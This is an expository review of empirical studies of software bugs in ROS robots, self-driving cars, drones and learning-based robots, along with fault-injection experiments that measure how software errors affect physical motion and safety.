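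Most fixes were small. More than half changed 12 lines or fewer, 64% changed a single file, and 91% involved only one programming language. The failures were harder to trace because a wrong value often appeared several programs away from the line that produced it.

### Which software failures reach the robot

At the software level, the most common failure is wrong behaviour, meaning that a component keeps running but produces wrong values or takes the wrong branch in its logic. Timperley and colleagues put 68 bugs in this class. Another 54 stopped the software from building or installing, and 15 made a component freeze. Twenty affected only what an operator sees or types, seven disrupted messages between components, and two slowed a component down. The published table omits the number of crashes, but the preprint, Timperley (2024), lists 40.

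The researchers then found that 115 bugs caused a failure that someone watching the whole robot would have noticed. A few of these bugs are counted in two categories.

| System-level failure | Bugs | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving incorrectly | 44 | 36 from wrong values or logic |
| Loss of a function | 42 | 20 from crashes, 12 from wrong values or logic, 8 from messaging, 2 from freezes |
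| Unresponsive to the operator | 26 | 20 from crashes or freezes |
| Misleading or missing status information | 11 | 9 from wrong values or logic |
| Too slow | 7 | crashes, freezes and slow components |

(The eight messaging failures in the second row cannot be squared with the seven in the whole collection, so one of those counts is off by one.)

The first row matters most for safety. In 36 of the 44 cases where the robot did the wrong thing, the faulty component was still running. A common safeguard, a supervisor program that restarts dead nodes, could have helped in at most eight of the 44. Crashes mostly caused the robot to lose something instead, such as the camera or the link to the arm.

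The 44 bugs vary considerably in severity. One Kobuki base did wheelies when told to move from rest, because nothing smoothed its acceleration. Wrong joint limits in the description of an industrial arm let it collide with itself. A paused Motoman arm could resume moving immediately, which is dangerous if someone has reached in because the arm had stopped.

Performance bugs can take a while to show. One in geometry2 leaked about 15 megabytes of memory a second. A computer with 8 gigabytes free would run out in roughly nine minutes, so a five-minute test would miss the bug.

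The remaining 106 bugs had no meaningful effect on the robot as a whole. Of these, 63 appeared while the software was being built, before there was a running robot to affect. The other 43 make up 28% of the 156 bugs that failed at start-up or later, but this is not the rate at which robots mask errors, because not all of the 43 produced a wrong value that a later program could absorb. In one, Kobuki's software handled an exception correctly but logged it as an error, which alarmed users for no reason.

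The system-level labels are also less certain than the software-level ones, because bug reports often leave out what the robot was doing at the time. In those cases, Timperley and colleagues made what they call an educated guess from experience.

### Five bugs followed from code to motion

**A lost fraction reverses a robot's turn.** Kobuki's *Serial Protocol* explains that the Kobuki base takes one speed in millimetres per second and one radius in millimetres, rather than a speed for each wheel, and drives along an arc of that radius. The centre of the arc is on the robot's left if the radius is positive and on its right if it is negative. The direction of turn depends on the signs of both numbers, so the robot turns the other way if one sign is wrong.

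The driver calculates these two numbers from the requested forward speed and rate of turn, then stores each as a "short", a 16-bit whole number, which discards everything after the decimal point. Timperley and colleagues record a bug in which this loss, inside a repeated calculation, made the robot move in the opposite direction in special cases.

The formulas in the driver source that ROS publishes show how a lost fraction could do that. This example illustrates the mechanism but does not trace the recorded bug line by line. Suppose the navigation software commands a base with wheels 230 mm apart to move backwards at 0.6 mm/s while turning left at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. The driver should send a speed of −58 and a radius of −1. Both are negative, so the robot turns left. But suppose an earlier step has already cut the −0.6 to 0. The speed calculation then treats the command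 as forward motion and produces +57. If the radius still comes from the uncut value, it remains −1, and the robot turns right at almost exactly the rate requested for the left. Both numbers are well within the normal range, and the program reports no error.

The drone position reported as (*x*, *x*, *x*) came from one mistaken parameter name in MAVROS. In the 2019 talk, Timperley groups it with another MAVROS bug under "dangerous defaults". In that bug, a script that forwards commands to the autopilot, each with up to seven numbers, passed on only six. The receiving function treats any missing number as irrelevant and fills in a placeholder. In MAVLink, the protocol these autopilots use, the seventh number in the take-off command is the altitude. Commands that need only six numbers still worked, so a developer who tested one of those would have seen nothing wrong.

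The 11 status failures include the MAVROS joint readings that other nodes discarded as stale because they had no time of measurement. Timperley and colleagues trace the problem to a variable that was never set and so kept its default value. A default time of zero usually means a date in 1970, which makes a reading look decades old to the receiver. The visible symptom was in the robot's display, not in its movement. That is less serious than a wrong turn, but an operator who watches the display to decide when to intervene would be relying on outdated information.

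One Kobuki bug made the program ignore SIGTERM, the signal normally used on Linux to tell a program to shut down in an orderly way, for example by halting the motors before it exits. If the robot had begun to behave dangerously, the operator could not have ended its software safely in this way. Like the dead bumper described earlier, the fault makes no difference on an ordinary run, so it may go unnoticed until someone urgently needs the robot to stop.

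One wrong topic name in a launch file stopped a Kobuki robot from moving. Kobuki has a node that chooses between competing velocity commands, such as those from a joystick and the docking program, and sends the chosen one to the motor driver. The node published on a topic ending in "output". The launch file was supposed to connect that topic to the driver by renaming it, but it renamed one ending in "mux_cmd_vel", which the node never used. ROS still accepted the instruction, and both programs started. The fix changed one line. This failure is safe on a flat floor, and anyone who switches the robot on will notice it.

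### Which task, and who noticed

Every ROBUST record has a field for the robot task that the bug directly affects, such as perception, localisation or planning. Another field records whether the bug was found by the build system, static analysis, an assertion, a runtime check, a failing test or a developer. Totals for these fields would help show which tasks the bugs affect most and which checks find bugs, but Timperley and colleagues publish none, and neither does the repository's README.

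Two complete records show what the fields contain. In the record from the preprint by Timperley, a Kobuki base told to reverse very slowly while turning left reversed while turning right. The task is "locomotion" and the detection entry is "developer". A contributor reported the bug on 22 February 2013, and the fix followed three days later. In the record from Timperley's 2019 talk, a TurtleBot's image-processing node crashed because its package did not list a library the node needed, so no camera images arrived. The task is "vision" and the detection entry is "runtime crash".

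The records are public, with one file per bug, so somebody could count them after some cleaning. One record uses the term "vision", which presumably means the same as "perception" in the published list of examples. The codes for fault and failure are swapped in the Kobuki record, which lists the calculation error as the failure and the unintended motion as the fault.

The list of projects gives a rough idea of what such a count would find. Arm drivers, MAVROS and geometry2 supply 129 of the 208 bugs in the breakdown, and the low-level Kobuki software brings the total to 186, or 89%. Care-O-bot, the only project in the sample whose software includes object recognition, localisation and collision-free path planning, supplies 11 bugs across all its parts. ROBUST therefore has a lot of evidence about the software closest to the motors and very little about perception and planning. A low count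 for planning would mostly reflect the choice of projects. The researchers present their numbers as a description of the collection and do not claim that the sample represents ROS software as a whole.

Of the 156 fixed bugs that caused failures at start-up or while the software was running, only 15 (just under 10%) had a test included in the fix. Timperley and colleagues counted a fix as tested if it added or changed a file with "test" in its path, then checked the rest by hand. Developers may well have tried the other 141 fixes on real robots, but those trials would not catch the same mistake if someone reintroduced it when rewriting the code.

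Part of the reason is the test oracle problem, which is that somebody has to decide whether a robot's movement was right. Timperley and colleagues found that detecting the 115 visible failures relied heavily on people watching. This is only a partial explanation, because a test for the Kobuki reversal needs no robot and runs in milliseconds. It can input a slow backwards speed and a left turn, then check that the two output numbers have the same sign. The researchers also note that every bug in the collection has a report against a particular software component, so a test at that level may have been possible. Nobody has yet shown for how many of the 156 it was.

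### Bugs between components

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues covers some of what ROBUST misses. They looked only for interaction bugs, which occur in the exchange between two programs, between software and hardware, or between the robot and its surroundings. Their ten projects all run on ROS 2 and include Navigation2, the main navigation package for mobile robots, and MoveIt2, which plans the motion of arms. Nearly half of the bugs they analysed, 56, came from those two projects.

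The researchers started with 1,402 closed reports labelled as bugs, searched them for words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware", and read the matches. They found 364 interaction bugs, about a quarter of the total. The true share is probably higher, since the keywords will have missed some and the researchers dropped any report that had no fix or that they could not fully understand. They then closely analysed 121 of the 364 bugs, chosen at random.

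Of the 121 bugs, 83 were in how ROS programs interacted. In 23 of these, the developers had connected the programs wrongly, mostly through mismatched names and prefixes like those described at the start. Seventeen involved messages with missing or misread contents. Another 12 were timing errors. In one Navigation2 bug, the localisation node crashed because it received a new map and released the old map's memory while another part of the node was still using that map to interpret a laser scan. The crash depends on when a scan arrives, so the robot can run for weeks without trouble.

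Eleven more involved the executor, the part of ROS that decides when each of a node's message-handling functions may run. In a MAVROS bug, one function waited for a reply, but the function that would process the reply could not run until the first had finished, so both waited forever.

Of the remaining 38 bugs, 18 involved hardware and 20 involved the environment. In one hardware bug, a steering controller in ros2_controllers, a standard set of ROS 2 motor controllers, sent a velocity where the documentation called for a position. Nine of the environment bugs concerned collision detection. One of these, in MoveIt2, left an object's shape out of the scene that the planner checks, so the arm could hit the object.

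Chen and colleagues could determine how 86 of the 121 bugs affected the robot. They sorted those 86 by the stage of the robot's work that went wrong.

| Stage | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task reception | 4 | the robot ignored a task without notice (2) or kept rejecting tasks (2) |
| Perception | 16 | it misjudged its surroundings (9) or its own state (7) |
| Planning | 9 | it planned a path through an obstacle (4), planned one that broke its own limits or left the map (4), or chose the wrong action (1) |
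| Execution | 57 | software crashed (27), the robot failed to start (11), did something other than what the user ordered (8), failed to stop properly (7), or gave faulty collision warnings (4) |

The table places two thirds of interaction bugs in execution, when the robot is carrying out its task, and only a tenth in planning. However, execution includes every software crash, whichever program crashed. In one Navigation2 bug, the path-planning program crashed when several moving obstacles approached, because a function that clears obstacles from the map received a line that started and ended at the same point. An engineer would call that a planning bug, but the table counts it under execution. Without the 27 crashes, 59 bugs remain, of which 30 are in execution, 16 in perception (27%), 9 in planning (15%) and 4 in task reception.

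The perception bugs were often mistakes in handling data that the sensor had measured correctly. A driver for Intel's RealSense depth cameras used calibration data that did not match the images, which made a flat floor appear sloped. A planner relying on this output might keep the robot from crossing an empty room, or treat a real ramp as flat.

The seven failures to stop have the clearest link to physical danger. In one, the software failed to handle an exception and the robot kept moving at its last commanded velocity. In another Navigation2 report, a user pressed "cancel" during navigation, which crashed the control program, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

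These cases suggest that crashes may be less safe than the ROBUST records imply. In ROBUST, half of the 40 crashes left the robot without a function, and few led to wrong motion. But a crash in the program that sends velocities is safe only if lower-level code halts the wheels when the commands stop. The crashed program's bug record will not show whether this happens, since the lower-level code may belong to another project.

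The two studies' percentages should not be compared directly because they count different things. ROBUST classifies bugs by what an observer would see and can give a bug more than one label. Chen and colleagues classify each bug once, by the stage it affects, and leave out bugs within a single component, which would exclude many of ROBUST's arithmetic mistakes.

### What fixed bugs cannot show

A bug enters these collections only if somebody noticed it, reported it publicly and, nearly always, fixed it. ROBUST contains two unfixed bugs out of 221, and Chen and colleagues excluded reports without a fix. This favours bugs that occur consistently. Users quickly report a bug that stops a robot from moving at all, but they may not report one that makes it swerve once a month because two messages arrived in the wrong order. If they do, developers may close the report because they cannot reproduce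 the bug. The count of 20 concurrency bugs in ROBUST may well understate how common such bugs are.

Mistakes in fitting parts together are also underreported, for a different reason. A company that misspells a topic name in its own launch file corrects the file without reporting the mistake to the component's public issue tracker. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) studied questions on ROS Answers, until recently the main help forum for ROS, partly because issue trackers tend to cover bugs in single components more than problems in making components work together. ROBUST's 28 configuration faults are therefore mostly ones that project maintainers shipped to everybody. The number made by users is unknown and could be much larger.

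The bug records also lack data on how much the software was used. Kobuki has 57 bugs in ROBUST and Motoman has 22, but a cheap base that many students and hobbyists own will attract more reports than an industrial arm driver. Without the number of robots and the hours they ran, nobody can convert either count into a failure rate or work out how many times per thousand hours a given bug would cause a dangerous movement. Neither study grades failures by the harm they did, so a robot that turns the wrong way in a laboratory counts the same as one that does so beside a staircase.

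Bug records from these projects contain almost no learned-model errors, because researchers find bugs through the commits that fix them and these errors leave no such commit. ROBUST also stops in 2018 and draws on projects that contain little machine learning. Records from self-driving cars and learning-based robots cover more machine-learning software, but they have the same difficulty with learned-model errors.

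Finally, a bug report describes one outcome on one robot. The error that reversed a Kobuki base's turn might have made a robot with a separate heading sensor stop and report a fault, or sent a heavier robot into a wall. Measuring how often a given kind of error affects a robot's movement requires introducing the same error into a running robot many times under varied conditions.

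## Bug records from self-driving cars, drones and learning-based robots

ROBUST contains little perception or planning software, so it cannot show which of the two has more bugs. Apollo and Autoware are better sources for this question because each project publishes the code and fix history of a whole driving system. Garcia and colleagues used those histories to count the bugs in each module up to mid-2019. Both projects have changed a great deal since then, so the count is mainly useful as a baseline.

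### Apollo and Autoware up to 2019

Garcia and colleagues searched the titles and tags of accepted code changes for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault". Two researchers then examined each match independently and resolved any disagreements. The final set has 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, although 45 of the Autoware entries are duplicates.

They labelled each bug by the module that contained it and by its symptom. Eight of the symptoms directly affect driving: errors in lane position, speed, stopping, turning, trajectory, traffic lights, obstacle handling and the car's estimated position.

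| Module | Bugs | Affected driving | Crashed the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 135 | 90 | 8 |
| Perception | 83 | 12 | 20 |
| Localisation | 57 | 13 | 11 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Prediction | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything else (drivers, tools, documentation and so on) | 194 | 6 | 14 |

Planning code had 27% of the bugs but 64% of those that affected driving. Garcia and colleagues report 62% (87 bugs) for the second figure because they count only five of the eight driving symptoms in it. Two thirds of planning bugs affected driving, compared with about one in seven perception bugs. Perception bugs more often stopped the software from running. Of the 83 perception bugs, 20 crashed the software and another 19 kept it from building.

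The figure of 12 for perception probably understates the effect of perception bugs on driving. If the perception program crashes on a moving car, the result may be dangerous, but it is rarely clear from the reports whether the car would stall, refuse to move or keep accelerating. Garcia and colleagues therefore left these crash bugs out of the driving total.

Wrongly implemented algorithms caused half of the 140 driving bugs. Fixing an algorithm bug took 104 lines of code on average. A few very large fixes can raise an average, but this is still far more than in ROBUST, where more than half the fixes changed 12 lines or fewer. Overall, wrong algorithms caused 139 bugs and wrong configuration caused 136, but only five of the configuration bugs affected driving. Most configuration mistakes stopped the software from building, so they could not affect driving. Memory and concurrency mistakes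 caused one driving bug each.

A typical planning bug appears only in a particular situation, so a test drive can miss it. In one Autoware report, the steering became unstable when the car reached the last waypoint of its route, because the planned rate of turn was wrong there.

### Why planning leads, and what the counts leave out

The two projects differ greatly in where their bugs occurred. In Apollo, planning had 93 bugs, perception 30 and localisation 10. In Autoware, perception had 53, localisation 47 and planning 42. Planning therefore led the combined total up to 2019 only because of Apollo. Apollo also accounts for 100 of the 140 driving bugs, but Garcia and colleagues warn that its developers may have put more effort into finding and fixing them.

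There are still good reasons to expect many planning bugs. A conventional planner has hand-written logic for each road situation, such as an intersection, a parked lorry or a U-turn, and each addition can introduce a mistake. A detector that performs poorly on a new kind of vehicle often needs more training data rather than a code change, and retraining leaves no bug fix in the code history. Planning bugs are also easier to see because only control runs after planning, so little software can mask a bad plan, whereas tracking, prediction and planning can all compensate for an error in perception. This would help explain why so many more planning bugs had driving symptoms.

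Bug counts also depend on the amount of code. Apollo had about 345,000 lines of C++ and Python in 2019 and Autoware about 179,000, which gives roughly 0.7 and 1.4 recorded bugs per thousand lines. Garcia and colleagues do not give line counts by module, so it is unclear whether planning code, which had 38% of Apollo's bugs, is unusually prone to them. It would be if it made up 10% of the code, but at 40% it would have slightly fewer bugs than its size predicts.

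The counts are also a poor guide to severity. The stopping and parking category covers a car that fails to stop in an emergency as well as one that parks slightly outside its space, and each counts as one bug. Only five of the 499 reports were explicitly about safety or security. One was in planning, none were in perception or localisation, and the other four were in shared tools, communication with the vehicle and the packaging of the software. Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs are likely to be safety-critical. They applied the safety label only when a report clearly stated the risk, so the low number mostly reflects how developers write bug reports.

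### The same projects four years later

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, returned to Apollo and Autoware and collected 1,331 bug fixes dating up to November 2023. They are a different team from the one that studied interaction bugs in ROS, but they include two researchers from the 2019 count, so their study extends that work without checking it independently.

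The researchers kept only fixes that changed a single file, so that one code change would not mix several bugs, but this excludes bugs that needed coordinated changes in two modules. They labelled each fix by the kind of repair it made, such as improving path planning or correcting the flow of data, and a fix could have several labels. They do not publish the number of bugs in each module, but adding up the labels in their chart puts roughly 45% of them in planning. The earlier count put 27% of bugs there. The rise is partly due to the method, because a complicated planning fix can get more labels than a one-word correction to a driver.

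The clearest change is in Autoware, where repairs to path planning make up 27.3% of the labels, compared with 9.2% in Apollo. In the 2019 data, Apollo supplied most of the planning bugs and Autoware had more in perception. Chen and colleagues point out that Autoware's planning module has more code and more parts than Apollo's, and that Autoware accepts more outside contributions. Autoware had also gone through a major rewrite by then. It supplied 993 of the 1,331 fixes, so the combined results mostly reflect Autoware.

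Planning has about 50 sub-modules in each project, but most of its bugs are in two of them. The behaviour path planner, which chooses the route through traffic, accounts for 51%, and the behaviour velocity planner, which adjusts speed for situations along the way, accounts for 18.5%. The most common driving-related changes were to obstacle avoidance (98), stopping and parking (88), speed (76) and lane changes (60). There were 29 changes to object detection.

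Localisation seems to have become less prominent. In a breakdown by algorithm, eight fixes concerned localisation and position estimation, against 82 for evasive manoeuvres. Some of the decline may come from relabelling, because the boundaries between modules also moved. Chen and colleagues list changes to mapping with NDT, a method for matching lidar scans, under perception, while Garcia and colleagues describe NDT as part of localisation.

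One of the 1,331 fixes shows how a bug can arise in handling data passed between modules. A program received signal data from the car's own perception and from an external source. It was meant to delete the perception data if it was too old, but it deleted the usable external data instead and kept the stale data. The fix changed one variable name. Chen and colleagues class the bug as a failure to adapt to the environment, a category they found almost entirely in perception, although the mistake was in how the program managed its data and not in how it recognised anything.

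Fixes for data-flow bugs, in which one part of the program passes the wrong value to another or uses a value wrongly, made up 13.6% of all labels and appeared across the modules. Such a bug can make the planner misbehave even when the planning logic is correct.

### Drones

A drone autopilot mainly reads its sensors, estimates its position and attitude, follows a mission and drives the motors, and it usually has no detector for pedestrians or lanes. In *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Taylor, Boubin and colleagues examined 277 bugs that users and developers of ArduPilot and PX4 reported between 2016 and 2020. They kept only closed reports with a "bug" label and an accepted fix, and removed bugs in the build system and general-purpose libraries.

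A bug counted as dangerous if it made the drone hit something or fly away, meaning that the pilot lost control of it. Of the 277 bugs, 59 (21%) were dangerous, and 248 could each be placed in a single subsystem.

| Subsystem | Bugs | Physical crashes | Fly-aways | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface, including sensor drivers | 71 | 23 | 0 | 32% |
| Navigation (waypoints and missions) | 66 | 11 | 2 | 20% |
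| State estimation | 47 | 4 | 7 | 23% |
| Communication with the ground | 35 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Motor control | 29 | 4 | 2 | 21% |

Bugs in state estimation, the drone's version of localisation, made up 17% of the bugs in the study but caused seven of the 12 fly-aways. This fits how an autopilot works. A drone with a wrong position estimate keeps flying and corrects its course towards the wrong place, while a fault in the hardware interface is more likely to stop the software or cut off the motors.

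Logic bugs caused 18 crashes and sensor bugs caused 17, so the table from Taylor and colleagues does not quite support their description of mishandled sensor readings as the leading cause of crashes. Each sensor bug was more dangerous, though, with 27% of the 63 sensor bugs leading to a crash compared with 10% of the 183 logic bugs. Memory bugs were rarer and more dangerous still, with 11 crashes from 13 bugs. If an autopilot closes in flight after reading invalid memory, as a desktop program usually does, nothing is left controlling the aircraft.

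In one ArduPilot bug, the navigation code compared the drone's GPS speed with its stall speed, below which a wing no longer provides enough lift. When the GPS failed, it reported a speed of zero, so the software registered a stall and a crash, and switched off the motors in mid-flight. The fix was to check that the GPS was working before using its speed.

Commands to ArduPilot can give altitude above sea level or above the launch site, and one logic bug made the code treat a sea-level value as if it were measured from the launch site. If the launch site is 300 m above sea level and the pilot asks for 350 m above sea level, the drone should fly 50 m above the site but would climb to 350 m above it. MAVLink has 21 kinds of coordinate frame, and some of its messages use metres while others use centimetres. About one in ten of the logic bugs involved a wrong unit conversion.

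Taylor and colleagues also put five of the sensor bugs back into the autopilot software and flew simulated missions while making sensors fail. Three of the bugs appeared in flight modes that the original reports had not mentioned, and the failure of a different sensor could trigger two of them. One PX4 report described a drone that lost its GPS and then ran low on battery. The low-battery routine tried to fly home or land, could not do so without a position, and left the drone hovering until the battery ran out. In simulation, losing the compass had the same effect as losing the GPS.

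These replays suggest that a bug report describes only some of the conditions that trigger a bug, so an operator who avoids the reported conditions may still trigger it. The replays covered five bugs, all triggered by sensor failure, so they cannot show how common this is. The delay before anything visibly went wrong ranged from under three seconds to more than ten. A drifting position took longest to notice, and an operator would have had to watch for it throughout.

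Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, collected 569 bugs from the same two autopilots. They judged 168 (30%) to be specific to drones and sorted those by cause rather than by subsystem. One of the eight causes is a wrong or missing limit. PX4 has 1,306 configurable limits, such as the fastest speed or steepest angle allowed. In one bug, the software did not check a calculated target velocity against the maximum, and the drone flew away. In another, the allowed range for a throttle command was −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so an aeroplane-style drone could receive a command for negative thrust, which would make it crash.

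Zampetti, Kapur and colleagues (2022) took a wider sample in *An Empirical Characterization of Software Bugs in Open-Source Cyber-Physical Systems*. They studied 655 bugs from 14 projects in which software senses and controls physical equipment. The projects cover drones, cars, robots and Arduino, a family of small programmable circuit boards. Of the bugs, 389 were mistakes in the program's logic and calculations, 88 were in configuration and 84 were in the interfaces between components. Only 28 came directly from the hardware, for example from a full memory card or a sensor that sent false values.

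Zampetti and colleagues found that 194 of the bugs they studied (30%, although the paper prints 33.4%) were specific to cyber-physical systems. This closely matches the drone study's result, but it is weaker confirmation than a match between independent samples would be, because both studies rely largely on ArduPilot and PX4. Those two projects supplied about 60% of the reports from which Zampetti and colleagues drew their sample.

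Their examples show how an ordinary missing check can matter more on a machine that moves. In ArduPilot, the altitude from a barometer became "not a number", the value a computer gives for an undefined calculation. The position filter probably kept using it, because that part of the code did not check whether the barometer was healthy. In another bug, the autopilot recorded engine speed only while the speed sensor was marked healthy, but a stopped propeller sent no signals, so the sensor was marked unhealthy. If the engine stopped in the air, the operator's display would never show a speed of zero.

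### Robots run by learned models

Bug reports for robots whose behaviour comes mainly from trained models have begun to appear in large numbers. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, collected 885 bugs from 80 public projects. "Embodied" means that the model controls a physical body, such as an arm or a humanoid. The projects include software from Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, and NVIDIA's GR00T, a model for controlling them. The researchers accepted a bug only if it had a harmful effect and they could either reproduce it or find videos or images in the report that showed how to reproduce it.

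The modules differ from those in a self-driving car. Simulation had the most bugs, with 230, followed by learning (139), grasping (115), configuration (75) and sensor data handling (69). Navigation had only 17. Most of these robots manipulate objects on a table or in a room, so grasping has much of the role that planning has in a car.

Many simulation bugs stay on a developer's computer and never reach a robot. Of the 136 bugs that put a wrong picture or control on a screen, 94 were in simulation. Other simulation bugs can affect a robot through training. Suppose a simulator gives a cup a rougher surface than a real one. A robot trained in that simulator can learn to hold the cup with a light grip, and will drop real cups. It will keep using that grip after the simulator is corrected, until somebody retrains the model. The most common type of bug in the collection, with 168 cases, was incomplete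 modelling of physical features such as soft objects and fluids.

A mistake in ordinary code can also look like a fault in the model. Liao and colleagues recorded 104 bugs in which the model's output was unreliable, and traced 79 of them to conventional causes, such as an incorrect variable value or a misused software library. Conventional causes also accounted for 87 of the 89 cases in which the robot moved abnormally, for example with a jittering arm. Only 118 bugs in the whole collection, or 13%, had causes specific to this kind of robot, and 67 of those involved the AI model or its data.

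Such mistakes can occur in many places in the code around the model. A trained model often outputs numbers between −1 and 1, which another program converts into movements. Suppose an output of 1 means 5 cm for one arm, so 0.6 moves the hand 3 cm. If the configuration file comes from a larger arm on which 1 means 10 cm, the same output moves the hand 6 cm, which may push an object off the table. The model is working as trained, but an engineer who assumed it was at fault might spend weeks collecting more training data before checking the file.

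These proportions do not show that learned models are more reliable than the code around them, because many learned-model errors may never be recorded as bugs. The 885 bugs also come from projects under rapid development, many of them academic, and Liao and colleagues do not report how many hours the robots ran.

Defects4DeepNav, a catalogue published in 2025, collects failures and not just fixes, so it can include learned-model errors. It contains more than 100 failures of a commercial robot that runs open-source software and navigates the real world with a learned component. It provides the robot's sensor recordings for each failure, along with recordings of successful runs. The failures come from all 15 components of the navigation software, so on this robot the learned component is only one of many possible sources of failure. The catalogue covers a single robot, and the number of failures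 in each component depends on which ones the researchers chose to include.

Replacing several modules with one network removes some kinds of bug, such as a misnamed topic between detection and planning. Hand-written code remains in the training process and in the steps that prepare the sensor data and carry out the network's output. Faults also become harder to locate, because a single network may have no list of detected objects to compare with the planned path.

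### Which tasks are most affected

In self-driving cars, planning has the most recorded bugs and by far the most that visibly affect driving. In drones, the hardware interface and mission software have the most bugs, while errors in state estimation cause most fly-aways. In learning-based robots, simulation, learning and grasping have the most. The table gives each dataset's share of bugs by module, with the 2019 figures split by project because the two projects differ so much.

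| Dataset | What the shares count | Perception | Localisation | Planning | Other large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Apollo to 2019 | 243 bugs | 12% | 4% | 38% | documentation and minor parts 17% |
| Garcia and colleagues, Autoware to 2019 | 256 bugs | 21% | 18% | 16% | tools 16% |
| Chen and colleagues, both projects to 2023 | about 2,400 repair labels | no total published | no total published | about 45% | – |
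| Taylor and colleagues, ArduPilot and PX4 | 248 bugs | 29% (hardware interface) | 19% | 27% (missions) | communication 14% |
| Liao and colleagues, 80 learning-based projects | 885 bugs | 16% | no separate module | 2% (navigation) | simulation 26%, learning 16%, grasping 13% |
| ROS 2 interaction bugs | 86 bugs with a known effect | 19% (includes localisation) | – | 10% | execution 66% |

ROBUST is missing because it gives no totals by task. Wang et al. and Zampetti et al. sorted the bugs they studied by cause, so they don't report each module's share either.

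The columns are not exactly comparable across rows. "Perception" means detecting objects in a car, reading a barometer in a drone and interpreting a whole room in a learning-based robot. Drone navigation follows a list of waypoints and rarely has to predict what a pedestrian will do. The studies also record different things about each bug. Garcia and colleagues record the module that contains the mistake, while the ROS 2 study records the stage of the task that failed and classifies every crash under execution.

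Each component's share of the bugs depends a good deal on which bugs a study excludes. Taylor and colleagues removed build errors, which Garcia and colleagues kept. Excluding documentation, tools, middleware and software packaging cuts the 2019 car data from 499 bugs to 359, which raises planning's share from 27% to 38%, perception's from 17% to 23% and localisation's from 11% to 16%.

The selection rules also bias the datasets in different ways. A search for words such as "fix" finds changes that developers never labelled as bugs, a single-file rule excludes larger repairs, and a requirement for video evidence favours visible failures. Like the ROS records, the car and drone datasets do not record how far the vehicles travelled, so they give no failure rate for any module.

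## Experiments that inject faults into running robots

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers run a robot through the same task many times, corrupt something in its software in some of the runs, and compare the results. This lets them measure how often an error does no harm, which they can't learn from bug records. Simulated runs differ slightly even without a fault, so the researchers use a set of fault-free "golden" runs as a baseline.

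### What to corrupt, and how to score the harm

Engineers can inject a fault into one bit in a processor, a variable such as the throttle command, a message between two programs or a whole sensor stream. Messages are convenient targets on ROS robots because a launch file can rename the topics that carry them. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a racing car whose programs publish on renamed topics and a module that republishes each message under the original name. By default the module copies messages unchanged, but an engineer could make such a module multiply every speed by 3.6 to imitate a unit error. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses the same arrangement on a simulated TurtleBot3 to corrupt, drop or delay lidar and camera messages, and a separate script to kill whole nodes.

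Researchers also choose when a fault starts and how long it lasts. The toolkit released with *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* applies each sensor fault to consecutive frames and can leave clean frames before and after it. Faults that vary in severity are applied at one of four levels.

Collisions are the plainest measure of harm, but they are rare, so some studies measure the remaining safety margin instead. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define it as

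δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

where *d*<sub>safe</sub> is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is how far it will travel before it stops under the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is above zero, both along the road and across it, and the edges of the lane count as obstacles.

For a car braking in a straight line at a constant rate *a*, *d*<sub>stop</sub> is *v*²/(2*a*). At 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 93.5 m. If the road is clear for 113.5 m, δ is 20 m, and a throttle fault would have to add 3.4 m/s to reduce δ to zero. A fault that adds 2 m/s² of acceleration would take about 1.7 seconds to do that. If another car cuts in and δ falls to 2 m, an extra 0.36 m/s is enough, which the same fault would add in about 0.2 seconds. In one simulated crash, Jha and colleagues raised the throttle command from 0.2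 to 0.6 just after a lane change had cut δ from 20 m to 2 m.

### Random and targeted faults in two driving systems

Jha and colleagues built a tool called DriveFI and used it to inject faults into NVIDIA's DriveAV and Apollo 3.0. Both systems have changed greatly since 2019, so the measured rates are out of date, but the experiment clearly shows why random faults seldom cause accidents.

Jha and colleagues first flipped bits in the results of graphics-processor instructions while DriveAV drove three simulated motorway scenarios. Of 2,400 injections, 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% crashed or froze the software. No injection caused a hazard, defined as coming within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or straying 0.8 m from the lane centre. They expected backup systems to deal with the crashes and freezes. That assumption needs testing, since the Navigation2 bug reports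 include a robot that kept moving after its control program had crashed.

Next they corrupted the outputs of whole modules, using 41 fault types, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. Corrupting one output for a single frame, at a random moment, caused no hazards, but sustained corruption sometimes did. In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, and the car then braked and recovered. In an Apollo run, a throttle fault of the same length left the car too little time to stop.

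Each driving scenario has 98,400 possible single-frame faults (41 fault types in each of 2,400 frames). Testing them all at nine minutes a run would take 615 days. DriveFI therefore chooses faults with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving software depends on the others and on their values a moment earlier. The researchers trained it on normal runs and on runs with random faults. For each possible fault, the model predicts the car's speed, heading and steering one step later. DriveFI then recalculates δ and keeps the faults that turn a positive δ into zero or less.

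This search selected 561 faults across three Apollo scenarios in under four hours. When the researchers simulated them, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, and 95% of those hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The published speed-up of 3,690 times counts only the selection time. The simulations took another 54 hours, but the whole process was still at least 250 times faster than testing every fault in one scenario.

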